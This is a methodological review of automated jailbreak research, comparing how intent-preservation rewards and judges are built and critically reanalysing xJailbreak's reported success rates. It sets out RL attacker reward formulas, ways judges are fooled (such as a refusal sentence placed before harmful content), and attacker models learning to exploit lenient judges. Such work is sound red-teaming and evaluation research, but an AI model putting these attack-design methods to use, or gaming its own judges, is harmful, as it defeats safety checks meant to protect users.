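### Similarity as a cheap first filter

The usual reply is that the score can be useful without being perfect. Computing a cosine takes almost no computation, while each query to the target model takes time and money and may draw attention. In the example above, the threshold cuts the number of queries from 1,000 to 500 and discards only 50 faithful prompts. The correlations Cao reports also suggest that embeddings work well for identifying unrelated texts, so they should detect rewrites that have left the topic altogether.

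Embedding similarity is reasonable to use as a filter if it only rejects low-scoring prompts and a high score does not count as a success. The prompts that pass then need another check that is good at the cases where embeddings are weak, such as a question that keeps the topic but changes what the person asking would get. The agent also should not be rewarded for passing the filter. If it is, the error rates measured beforehand no longer apply, and the filter will let through more and more of the prompts it was meant to stop.

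The other condition is that false negatives are tolerable. A later check cannot recover a faithful rewrite that the filter has discarded, and the rewrites most at risk are those that express the request indirectly or surround it with other text. An attacker loses only one attempt with each discarded rewrite, but a developer who uses the attack to measure a model's safety will overestimate how safe the model is.

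## Can a language-model judge check intent more reliably?

A language-model judge can compare two texts directly and classify whether both request the same thing. This should help where embeddings fail, because adding "not" to a text may barely change its embedding but can reverse the judge's answer. But judges vary widely in accuracy. Some agree with people on nine replies out of ten, while others miss most of the harmful ones, and a judge's accuracy on one attack may not carry over to another. A success rate measured by a judge therefore means little until someone has compared that judge's labels with human labels on similar replies.

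### Judging the prompt or judging the reply

xJailbreak's intent score compares the rewritten prompt with the original, which needs no reply from the target model. However, a prompt can keep its intent and get the attacker nothing, for example because the target model takes the question in a harmless sense. A prompt can also seem to have drifted and still draw out the restricted information.

The alternative is to compare the target's reply with the original request, which is closer to what the attacker cares about. This requires a query for every judgement, and refusals all get the same low score, so the reward can become sparse again. The judge may also mistake a shared topic for an answer. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices without detection. The model explains how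 to investigate a break-in to one's own wallet, and the judge counts this as a successful jailbreak.

*SEMA* presents an attack that spreads a request over several messages, and it judges the last reply. The paper defines intent drift as a gradual shift from the original harmful intent towards harmless, irrelevant or incoherent topics. A small shift can help an attack by lowering the target's defences, but a large one makes the attack fail even if the target never refuses. Drift is especially likely when the attacker bases each message on the target's last reply, because one early deflection can steer the rest of the conversation towards harmless topics. SEMA's attacker avoids this by writing all its messages in advance.

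Its reward for intent is

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

where a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each score between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the last reply matches the original request, risk measures how harmful the reply is, and detail measures how specific it is. Only alignment depends on the original request. If the three scores were averaged instead, a reply could earn most of the reward without having anything to do with that request. The table compares the two rules on some invented scores.

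| Last reply | Alignment | Risk | Detail | SEMA's reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer to the request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague answer to the request | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Harmless but detailed reply on the same topic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Harmful answer to a different request | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The plain average ranks a answer to a different request above a vague answer to the right one, and SEMA's rule reverses that order. The rule still depends on an accurate alignment score. If the judge gave a detailed, harmless reply the full alignment score, that reply would earn about half the maximum.

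When the researchers removed the alignment term, average success on three target models fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the models refused less often. We would expect this pattern if the attacker had begun to drift from the original intent. The researchers also tried rewarding only the absence of refusal phrases. The attacker then learned to ask completely harmless questions, so the refusal rate and the judged success rate were both zero.

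Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, judged the prompt instead. ANCHOR tests command-line agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by running commands. It trains a model to rewrite illegal tasks with the reward

R = 0.5 × equivalence + 0.4 × non-refusal + 0.1 × format

For the equivalence term, a judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the rewritten task preserves the original intent, and the rating is divided by 10. The other two terms are each 0 or 1.

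Because the terms add up, an unchanged task that the target refuses earns 0.6. A harmless task that the target accepts earns 0.5, so abandoning the intent altogether lowers the reward. But a rewrite that only partly drifts, with an equivalence rating of 3 out of 10, earns 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.65 if the target accepts it, which is more than the refused faithful version. SEMA's product would also reward a drifted success more than a refusal, but with an alignment of 0.3 the reward would be at most 0.3, so the attacker would have much more to gain by recovering the intent.

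Song and Qi did a small human check of whether tasks judged equivalent really were, using the test tasks rather than the trained model's output. A language model first reworded 978 illegal tasks in neutral terms. A panel of three judges then approved 836 by majority vote as asking for the same actions and still breaking the same law. Of 30 approved tasks chosen at random, 26 clearly kept the illegal intent. The other four were not illegal as worded, but would have helped someone commit the original crime. With only 30 tasks, this result is consistent with a true rate between about 70% and 95%. The model that reworded the tasks had not been trained to satisfy the panel, so a trained attacker would probably find more of the panel's mistakes.

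### Replies that comply but do not help

A target model can stay on the subject and comply, yet give the attacker nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues blamed the way researchers measured success, which often meant checking only that the model had not refused. Their own scoring rule, StrongREJECT, is

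score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and convincing it is. SEMA's reward has the same shape, with alignment in place of the refusal term, and CHASE's bypass score uses the same three ratings.

To test the rule, five people rated 1,361 replies that four models gave to 17 attacks. The table compares several judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average bias is positive when a judge overstates success. Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the 17 attacks matches the human ranking, and 1 means the rankings are identical.

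| Judge | Average bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| The judge used in PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Most strikingly, attacks that scored better on the refusal-phrase measure tended to get worse ratings from people. Souly and colleagues attribute this to a loss of ability in the models. In two further experiments, rewriting prompts with the attacks' methods made models noticeably worse at answering them. An attack that gets past refusal by garbling the request may therefore also make the reply less coherent.

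The accuracy of StrongREJECT also depends on the model that applies it. Davis and colleagues applied the same rule with three newer but small models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Refusals, which should have scored 0, averaged about 0.3. On the human-rated StrongREJECT replies, the average error was between 0.24 and 0.39, whereas Souly and colleagues had reported 0.08 with GPT-4o-mini. Naming StrongREJECT without naming the model that applied it therefore does not fully specify the judge.

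### How often judges agree with people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human majority labels on 596 replies. The replies came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that has its own classifier for judging replies. Three of the judges were ordinary chat models instructed to act as graders. In the table, precision is how often people agreed when a judge flagged a reply as harmful, and recall is how often the judge flagged the replies that people called harmful. The last column is calculated from these two figures and the share of replies that people called harmful, about 45%.

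| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The reported success rate for the same 596 replies could be 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. When the chat models flagged a reply as harmful, they were usually right, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful replies. Gao did not tune the models' instructions, so better wording might have helped them catch more.

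These judges were also easy to mislead. When Gao put harmless text around unchanged harmful replies, the three chat models reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts. A sentence of refusal before the harmful content was often enough. A model that apologises and then answers anyway could therefore look much safer than it is. The HarmBench classifier changed only 3.4% of its verdicts, but an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30.

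Stronger models can do much better than a keyword check. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 replies, while a keyword check agreed on 62. The keyword check marked 53% of the harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, compared with 5% for GPT-4.

Even so, two capable judges can disagree enough to change how target models compare. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use outside tools, had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 judge the same 1,892 trials. For attacks on Llama 3.2, Haiku reported a success rate of 74.1% and GPT-5.5 reported 50.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku reported 34.0% and GPT-5.5 reported 41.0%. Of the nine target models, only the two Claude models looked more vulnerable with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Haiku may undercount successful attacks on models from its own developer,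 but the comparison included no human labels, so either judge could be wrong.

Davis and colleagues tried to make judging steadier by splitting it into narrower tasks. A language model sees only the reply and infers what request it would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. A separate query generates five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and picks whichever matches the original, or neither. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction is picked in most of the comparisons.

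With an ordinary yes-or-no judge, the measured success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on which of three language models was the judge. With the reconstruction method, it ranged from 36% to 48%. Each figure comes from a separate run in which the judge model also gave the attack feedback, so the first range may include real differences in the attack. The reconstruction method almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but its weakness was missing successful jailbreaks. Among replies that people said had fulfilled the request, its average error was 0.43 on substantive answers and 0.52 on incomplete ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 for the yes-or-no judge. Many of those replies did not contain enough information for the model to work out the original request.

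### When judges see only the hard cases

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give the harshest assessment in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five methods, including one that sent the original prompts unchanged, against four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. Four safety judges did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much.

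People labelled only the replies that another judge, a StrongREJECT classifier, had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result therefore shows how poorly judges separate real successes from apparent ones among flagged replies, not that they are no better than chance on all replies. The flagged replies are the ones that matter for a success rate, because the rate is a count of them.

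By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, but it also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm, which fits 22%.) Their standard was lenient, since a reply counted as harmful if it partly complied, even if its instructions would not have worked.

Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, Best-of-N, had the lowest corrected rate. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt, up to 10,000 per request in this study, and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, in 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% in 10,000. With enough attempts, an attack can be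 counted as successful on every request without producing anything harmful. A reinforcement-learning attacker could also learn to repeat such false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Gao recommends the same correction:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

On his data, the HarmBench classifier flagged about 315 of the 596 replies, a reported rate of 52.9%. Multiplying by its precision gives 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the 45.3% that people found. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. It lowers Qwen2.5-7B's reported rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is even further from the true rate.

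Precision also changes with the attack, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's data. If a weak attack has a true success rate of 5%, the classifier will flag 97.4% of the successes and 16% of the other replies, for a reported success rate of about 20%. Multiplying that by the earlier precision of 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. The classifier's precision on this attack is only about 0.24, because most of the replies are harmless and most of the flags fall on them.

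*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction that avoids this problem. It uses recall and specificity, the share of harmless replies that the judge correctly passes:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + recall − 1)

For the weak attack, this gives (0.200 + 0.841 − 1) / (0.841 + 0.974 − 1) = 0.05, which is right. The correction can't help if the judge performs at chance, because its specificity and recall then add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to 1.05, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

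The correction assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the new replies as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small or unrepresentative labelled samples make the corrected figures unstable, and that a correction based on one model's outputs may be wrong for another's. The Coin Flip results suggest that this risk is serious in jailbreak research, because judges' accuracy changed with the attack, the target model and the type of request.

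### When two success rates measure different things

Even a perfect judge does not guarantee that two success rates are comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates must estimate the same quantity and that each must estimate it accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with an earlier paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one, GCG. The new attack generated 392 replies per request and picked the most promising one, while GCG generated only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) that at least one of 392 is harmful. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better.

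Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each harmful prompt 50 times, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. In a large published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on the same model under a similar rule, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of an attack's apparent effectiveness may come from the number of attempts. The same caution applies to rewriting agents, which often get several attempts per request while the control gets one.

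Judge errors can violate the second condition. Suppose two target models both give harmful replies half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it labels 60% of all replies harmful. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it labels 46% harmful. The first model looks less safe, though only the judge's errors differ. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each target model and attack.

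The original requests can also be acceptable to answer, in which case an attack that preserves their intent perfectly has still not jailbroken the model. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, ten requests were meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of them, and that two were plainly acceptable.

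### What a sound intent check needs

A judge that supplied the reward should not also decide whether the finished attack works, because the attacker may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures this effect on mathematics problems, where a judge's verdict is the only reward and the correct answers are known. The researchers compare the number of wrong answers the judge accepts during training with the number it accepted before training. The increase shows what the model has learned to exploit, apart from the errors the judge was already making. Researchers could measure intent drift the same way by having people label prompts that the judge accepted before and after the attacker's training.

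A flaw in a judge does little harm if the model's answers rarely trigger it. In one run with a deliberately flawed judge, only 5 of 76,800 answers had the form that the judge wrongly accepted, and the model never learned to exploit it. In rewriting attacks, a model would probably learn to exploit a judge that accepts harmless questions on a related topic, since such questions are easy to produce by accident.

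*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives some evidence for using different systems to reward an attacker and to test it. Language-model judges supplied the reward, and a separate set of automated detectors tested the attacker. Training still improved the attacker's results on goals it had not trained on, which suggests that it had learned more than how to score well with its judges. Earlier trials that used a single detector as the reward produced simpler attacks and more exploitation of the reward.

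A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. People should therefore label some of the replies themselves, using replies from the same attack and target model as the success rate. The sample should include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because any successes it missed are among those it passed. It should also be separate from any examples used to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of coding agents, researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set.

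The sample that people check need not be huge, but its size limits how precise any claim can be. If people confirm 80 of 100 randomly chosen replies that the judge flagged as successes, the judge's precision is probably between 71% and 87%. A reported success rate of 50% would then mean a true rate of roughly 36% to 43%, before counting successes the judge missed. Two attacks whose reported rates differ by five points could easily be equally effective.

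A judge's errors matter most in a comparison of attacks when they fall more heavily on one attack than another. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, tested for this. A person labelled 250 replies from four versions of an attack, with extra replies from near the judge's cut-off, where a small error would change the verdict. The person and the judge agreed on 80% of them. Using the human labels instead would have changed the four success rates by 2 to 7 percentage points, but not the paper's main ordering of the conditions.

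## What did the xJailbreak experiments show?

Lee and colleagues report that xJailbreak succeeded on 63% to 80% of harmful requests, depending on the target model, and did better than the three attacks they compared it with. But when they replaced the trained agent with one that picked edits at random, the success rate fell by only one to three percentage points on three of the four targets. The experiments therefore give little evidence that the reward, including its embedding term, made the attack work.

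### How the attack was tested

Lee and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They used 80 to train the agent and 20 for validation, to check its progress on requests outside the training set. The target model during training was always Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the training with three random seeds, but ran the final test with only one.

The test used 100 instructions from MaliciousInstruct, a collection the agent had not trained on. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which all date from 2024. Success on GPT-4o is a poor guide to success on later models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 other published attacks under one set of rules, and average success was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1.

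Lee and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if it met three conditions: the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, a judge found that it was a valid answer, and the rewritten prompt got the top intent rating, "very similar". If the intent was only "somewhat related", they called it a soft jailbreak and did not count it.

Searching only for refusal phrases would again have overstated success. GPTFuzz, the genetic attack that earlier studies call GPTFuzzer, passed the refusal check every time on all four targets but succeeded only 6% to 24% of the time under the full rule. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also found that one attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model applied the StrongREJECT criteria.

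### The lead over other attacks

Besides GPTFuzz, the comparison included RL-JACK and Cipher, an older attack that does not use reinforcement learning.

| Target model | xJailbreak | RL-JACK | Cipher | GPTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 70% | 55% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 59% | 75% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 63% | 61% | 13% |

xJailbreak has the highest rate in every row, though its lead over Cipher is only two points on Llama and three on GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but they are easy to estimate. For a success rate p measured on n instructions, the standard error is

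√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.80 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 72% to 88%. A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both contribute error. With margins of error included, xJailbreak's lead over RL-JACK is 10 ± 12 points on Qwen, 18 ± 14 on Llama, 19 ± 13 on GPT-4o-mini and 12 ± 13 on GPT-4o. The lead is clear on Llama and GPT-4o-mini but could be chance on Qwen and GPT-4o.

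These margins are calculated as if the two attacks had faced different instructions. Both faced the same 100, so comparing the attacks on each instruction would probably be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. The margins also leave out variation between training runs, which can be large. In the RLbreaker experiments by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, five runs of one agent gave an interval 12 points wide.

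The lead over RL-JACK also calls for caution because RL-JACK's figures come from a version that Lee and colleagues rebuilt. The RL-JACK paper did not give its PPO settings, so they used their own, and they replaced its helper model, which followed instructions poorly. Rebuilding an attack can change its success rate considerably, so a rebuilt attack that scores 10 points lower than a rival may just be weaker than the original. Fang and colleagues compared their 30 rebuilt attacks with the published results and found an average gap of 5.7 points, with individual attacks up to 20 points higher or 16 lower. They also rebuilt five attacks from the papers' text without the original code. Those averaged 66.5% success, compared with 77.0% in the original papers and 86.3% when they had both the text and the code.

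RL-JACK was also at a disadvantage in training. Its agent learned from Qwen's replies, so the other three targets tested whether that training transferred. xJailbreak's agent, by contrast, did not learn from any target's replies.

Finally, the two attacks may have had different judges. According to the appendix, xJailbreak uses the altered Llama model to judge whether answers are valid, while RL-JACK uses GPT-3.5, and the rebuilt version follows RL-JACK. If testing used the same judges as training, part of xJailbreak's lead could come from a more lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues call such cases apples-to-oranges comparisons.

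### What did learning add?

Lee and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of xJailbreak. One picked at random from the same ten edits, one was trained without the intent score, and one was trained without the borderline score. The table gives each version's success rate, followed in brackets by the share of prompts the judge rated as having a very similar intent.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
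|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% (79%) | 63% (76%) | 78% (79%) | 75% (90%) |
| Random edits | 77% (71%) | 62% (67%) | 63% (69%) | 73% (73%) |
| No intent score | 74% (75%) | 31% (53%) | 60% (68%) | 47% (77%) |
| No borderline score | 64% (67%) | 58% (62%) | 36% (51%) | 63% (73%) |

Compared with random choice, training the agent added three points on Qwen, one on Llama and two on GPT-4o. These differences are unconvincing regardless of which instructions each method succeeded on. In the best case for training on Qwen, the two methods differed on only three instructions, and the trained agent succeeded on all three. If the methods were equally good, all three would still favor the same method a quarter of the time.

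On GPT-4o-mini, the trained agent led by 15 points, with a margin of error of 12. This would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but with four targets, the probability that at least one shows a difference this large by luck is about 7%. Learning may help on GPT-4o-mini and hardly at all elsewhere, but nothing in the method explains why, since the reward does not depend on the target.

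Random choice also did better than the trained RL-JACK agent on every target, by 4 to 17 points. Averaged over the four models, xJailbreak led RL-JACK by about 15 points and random choice led it by 9.5, so roughly two thirds of xJailbreak's improvement must come from something other than learning. Possible sources are the edits (xJailbreak changed two of the ten it took from RL-JACK) and the difference in judges. Chen and colleagues reported that the agent was necessary in their own tests of RL-JACK, but Lee's comparison includes no version of RL-JACK with random choice.

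Lee and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance "highlighted the importance of each component". For the agent, the results support that conclusion only on GPT-4o-mini. The limitations section fits the results better. There, they write that the quality of the edit instructions strongly affects success and that their method does nothing to improve those instructions.

Learning does seem to have changed how the attack succeeded. The trained agent's prompts got the top intent rating more often than randomly edited ones on all four targets, by 8 to 17 points. But replies to its prompts were judged valid less often on three targets, falling from 98% to 80% on Qwen, from 97% to 81% on Llama and from 92% to 80% on GPT-4o. The agent learned to satisfy the intent check, as one would expect from a reward that gives most of its weight to intent and none to the reply, but it lost about as much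 on the other conditions as it gained.

### The missing control

Comparison with random choice can show whether learning helps, but not whether rewriting the prompts does. The paper did not test the original instructions unchanged, so it's unclear how many of the 100 the models would have answered without rewriting. On the smaller models that Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested, between 14% and 39% of unmodified prompts counted as successes.

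A fair control would also need as many attempts as the attack, which can try up to ten rewrites per instruction. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests unmodified to Llama 2 7B. Their Qwen3 judge counted no successes with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

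The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In the same study, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 replies per request beat an attack allowed only one by 32 points. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Lee's paper gives RL-JACK and xJailbreak the same limit but does not report how many attempts GPTFuzz and Cipher had.

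### Success rates that the conditions do not allow

An attack succeeds only if it meets all three conditions. If every column in the results describes the same 100 attacks, the success rate can't be higher than the lowest of the three rates, or lower than their sum minus 200% (or zero, if that is negative). For example, if 90% of attacks meet each condition, 10% fail each one, so at most 30% fail at least one and at least 70% succeed.

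The published figures often break these limits. The table shows four cases.

| Attack and target | No refusal phrase | Same intent | Valid answer | Possible success rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 52% | 22% | 0–22% | 55% |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48% | 3% | 0–3% | 24% |
| xJailbreak, Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 79% | 80% | 57–79% | 80% |
| GPTFuzz, GPT-4o | 100% | 81% | 46% | 27–46% | 13% |

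Of the 28 combinations of attack and target, seven have a success rate above the maximum and one has a rate below the minimum. The full method's result on Qwen is too high by one instruction.

The success rates may still be right, because the columns may count different things. The three conditions might be averages over all attempts, while the success rate might be the share of instructions on which at least one attempt succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues describe the second measure as common, and the two can differ widely. If each reply to GPTFuzz had an independent 3% chance of being valid, the chance of at least one valid reply in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, which is high enough to allow the reported 24%.

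The intent ratings also suggest this. The judge rates a rewrite by comparing two prompts and doesn't consider the target's reply, so the same agent working on the same instructions should get about the same rating whatever the target is. But the full method's rating was 79% on Qwen and 90% on GPT-4o. If the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, the target affects which rewrites are produced and rated, so an average over attempts would vary between targets.

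The GPTFuzz result on GPT-4o does not fit this explanation, however. If at least 27% of attempts met all three conditions and every instruction had the same number of attempts, at least 27% of instructions would have had a success. Counting a condition as met for an instruction if any attempt met it could explain that row, but then no success rate could be above the lowest condition's rate. A single explanation covers both kinds of error only if some instructions had many more attempts than others. The appendices do not give the denominators. Lee and colleagues have released their code, which might settle the question.

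For now, the success rates are easier to interpret than the columns beside them, because a difference in measured intent between two versions of the attack could reflect different rewrites or just a different number of attempts.

### Removing one term of the reward

Without the intent score, the success rate fell by 32 points on Llama, 28 on GPT-4o and 18 on GPT-4o-mini, all more than sampling error can easily explain. On Qwen it fell by only 6. This fits the purpose of the score, since an agent that is not rewarded for preserving intent should drift from it more, and prompts that drift do not count as successes. Measured intent preservation also fell, by 4 to 23 points.

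Removing the borderline score lowered measured intent by 12 to 28 points, and on every target except Llama the drop was larger than when the intent score itself was removed. This is strange because the intent rating was then the agent's only reward, so the agent should have kept the intent at least as well as before. It should also have met more refusals, since it was no longer rewarded for making prompts look harmless. Refusals became clearly more common only on Qwen, where the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 98% to 92%. That share barely changed on the two GPT models and rose from 79% to 90% on Llama.

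The agent trained only on the intent rating got lower intent ratings than random choice on three targets, and the same rating on the fourth. A working learner should not do worse than chance on the one thing it is rewarded for. The uncertain denominators may partly explain this, but there is a similar problem with success rates, because with either reward term missing, the trained agent succeeded less often than random choice on all four targets.

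One plausible reason is that a trained agent settles on a few edits and repeats them even if they are poor, whereas random choice keeps trying different ones, which helps over ten attempts. Training may also have been unstable. If so, the drop in success after removing a term depends on both what the term contributes and how well that training run went.

Training was probably unstable, judging by the tests of the reward's weight α. At α = 0 only the intent score counts, at α = 1 only the borderline score counts, and the paper uses 0.2. Success on the training instructions was 98% at 0.2, 16% at 0.4 and 81% at 0.6. Gradually shifting the balance between the two scores should not cause such swings. An agent would also normally do best on the instructions it trained on, but at α = 0 success was 8% on the training instructions and 44% on the validation ones. The version without a borderline score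 should be equivalent to α = 0, yet it reached 64% on the test instructions with the same target.

The validation results provide no clear support for including the intent score, and the validation set is too small to show which weight is best. Success was 69% at the chosen weight and 75% with no intent score. The paper describes 20 validation instructions, which would make every rate a multiple of 5%, but these two rates and nearly all the others in the same row are multiples of one sixteenth. If there were 16 instructions, the two results are 11 and 12 successes, and the 95% interval for 11 out of 16 runs from about 44% to 86%. A separate test of the discount rate gave 81%, or 13 out of 16, for what is presumably the same set-up.

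### One model writes, rewards and judges

The altered Llama 3 8B writes the prompts and rates their intent during training. In the test, the same model also judges whether the intent survived and whether xJailbreak's answers are valid. Lee and colleagues report no human check of its judgments.

The intent rating is the most exposed to this circularity, because the agent trained to raise it. Averaged over the four targets, 70% of randomly edited prompts and 81% of the trained agent's prompts got the top rating. The agent could have learned to preserve intent, but it could equally have learned to write prompts that drift from the original intent in ways the Llama judge misses. Suppose 62.5% of prompts keep their intent in both cases, and the judge gives all of them the top rating. If it also gives the top rating to 20% of the drifted prompts, the total is 62.5% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 70%. If the agent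 then learns to produce drift that the judge misses half the time, the total rises to 81% with no improvement in intent. These error rates are invented, but the published results can't rule them out.

Even by Llama's own ratings, rewarding intent gave xJailbreak no consistent advantage over RL-JACK, which does not reward it. RL-JACK's prompts got the top rating more often than xJailbreak's on Qwen (85% vs. 79%), Llama (77% vs. 76%) and GPT-4o-mini (83% vs. 79%), and less often only on GPT-4o (70% vs. 90%). These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's training curves, where xJailbreak had consistently higher intent scores and RL-JACK resembled a random policy.

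The validity check has a different weakness. The paper describes it as a test of whether the reply meets the requirements of "the malicious prompt", but does not make clear whether that means the original prompt or the rewritten one. If the judge sees the rewritten prompt, the test never compares the target's reply with the original request. An attack would then count as a success when the two prompts seem alike and the reply answers the rewritten one, so only the intent rating would link the reply to the original request.

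### Limitations and replication

The paper lists two limitations: the borderline score is hard to normalise, and the method does not improve its edit instructions. It does not list the single test seed, the lack of an unmodified control or the shared judge as limitations.

xJailbreak does not seem to have been independently replicated or published in a peer-reviewed version. It is not among the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues based their study on RLbreaker instead. A replication would need a much larger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 77% and 80%, researchers would need about 2,900 instructions for each version of the attack. They would need fewer if they compared results instruction by instruction. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80%, like the one between RL-JACK and xJailbreak on Qwen,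 would take about 290 per version.

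## What do these attacks tell defenders about current models?

Most of the success rates in this literature come from older or smaller models with no separate safeguards, so they are a poor guide to the best-defended models of 2026. The attacks are still useful to defenders because they test whether a defence depends on a request's wording. Intent drift is also a problem for defenders when they train models on rewritten prompts, because if some of those prompts have become harmless, the model learns to refuse harmless questions.

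### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

xJailbreak trains its agent with an altered Llama 3 8B and then attacks other models, so it relies on the claim that models share a direction from harmful to harmless prompts.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a related idea on a much larger scale in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They sent the same 10,329 prompts (313 harmful requests, each altered in 33 ways) to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and collected ten replies per prompt from each model. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply against the original request with the StrongREJECT judge. A prompt's "strength" on a model was the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt counted as a success if the highest score passed 0.5.

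To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose hidden states lay nearest to it in each model, then measured how far the two models' lists overlapped:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If the lists share 60 prompts, the similarity is 60/140 = 0.43. Because all the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on how the models refuse.

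A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction tended to be better when the models were more similar. Predictions were never poor for very similar models, though they were also good for some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and prediction quality was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

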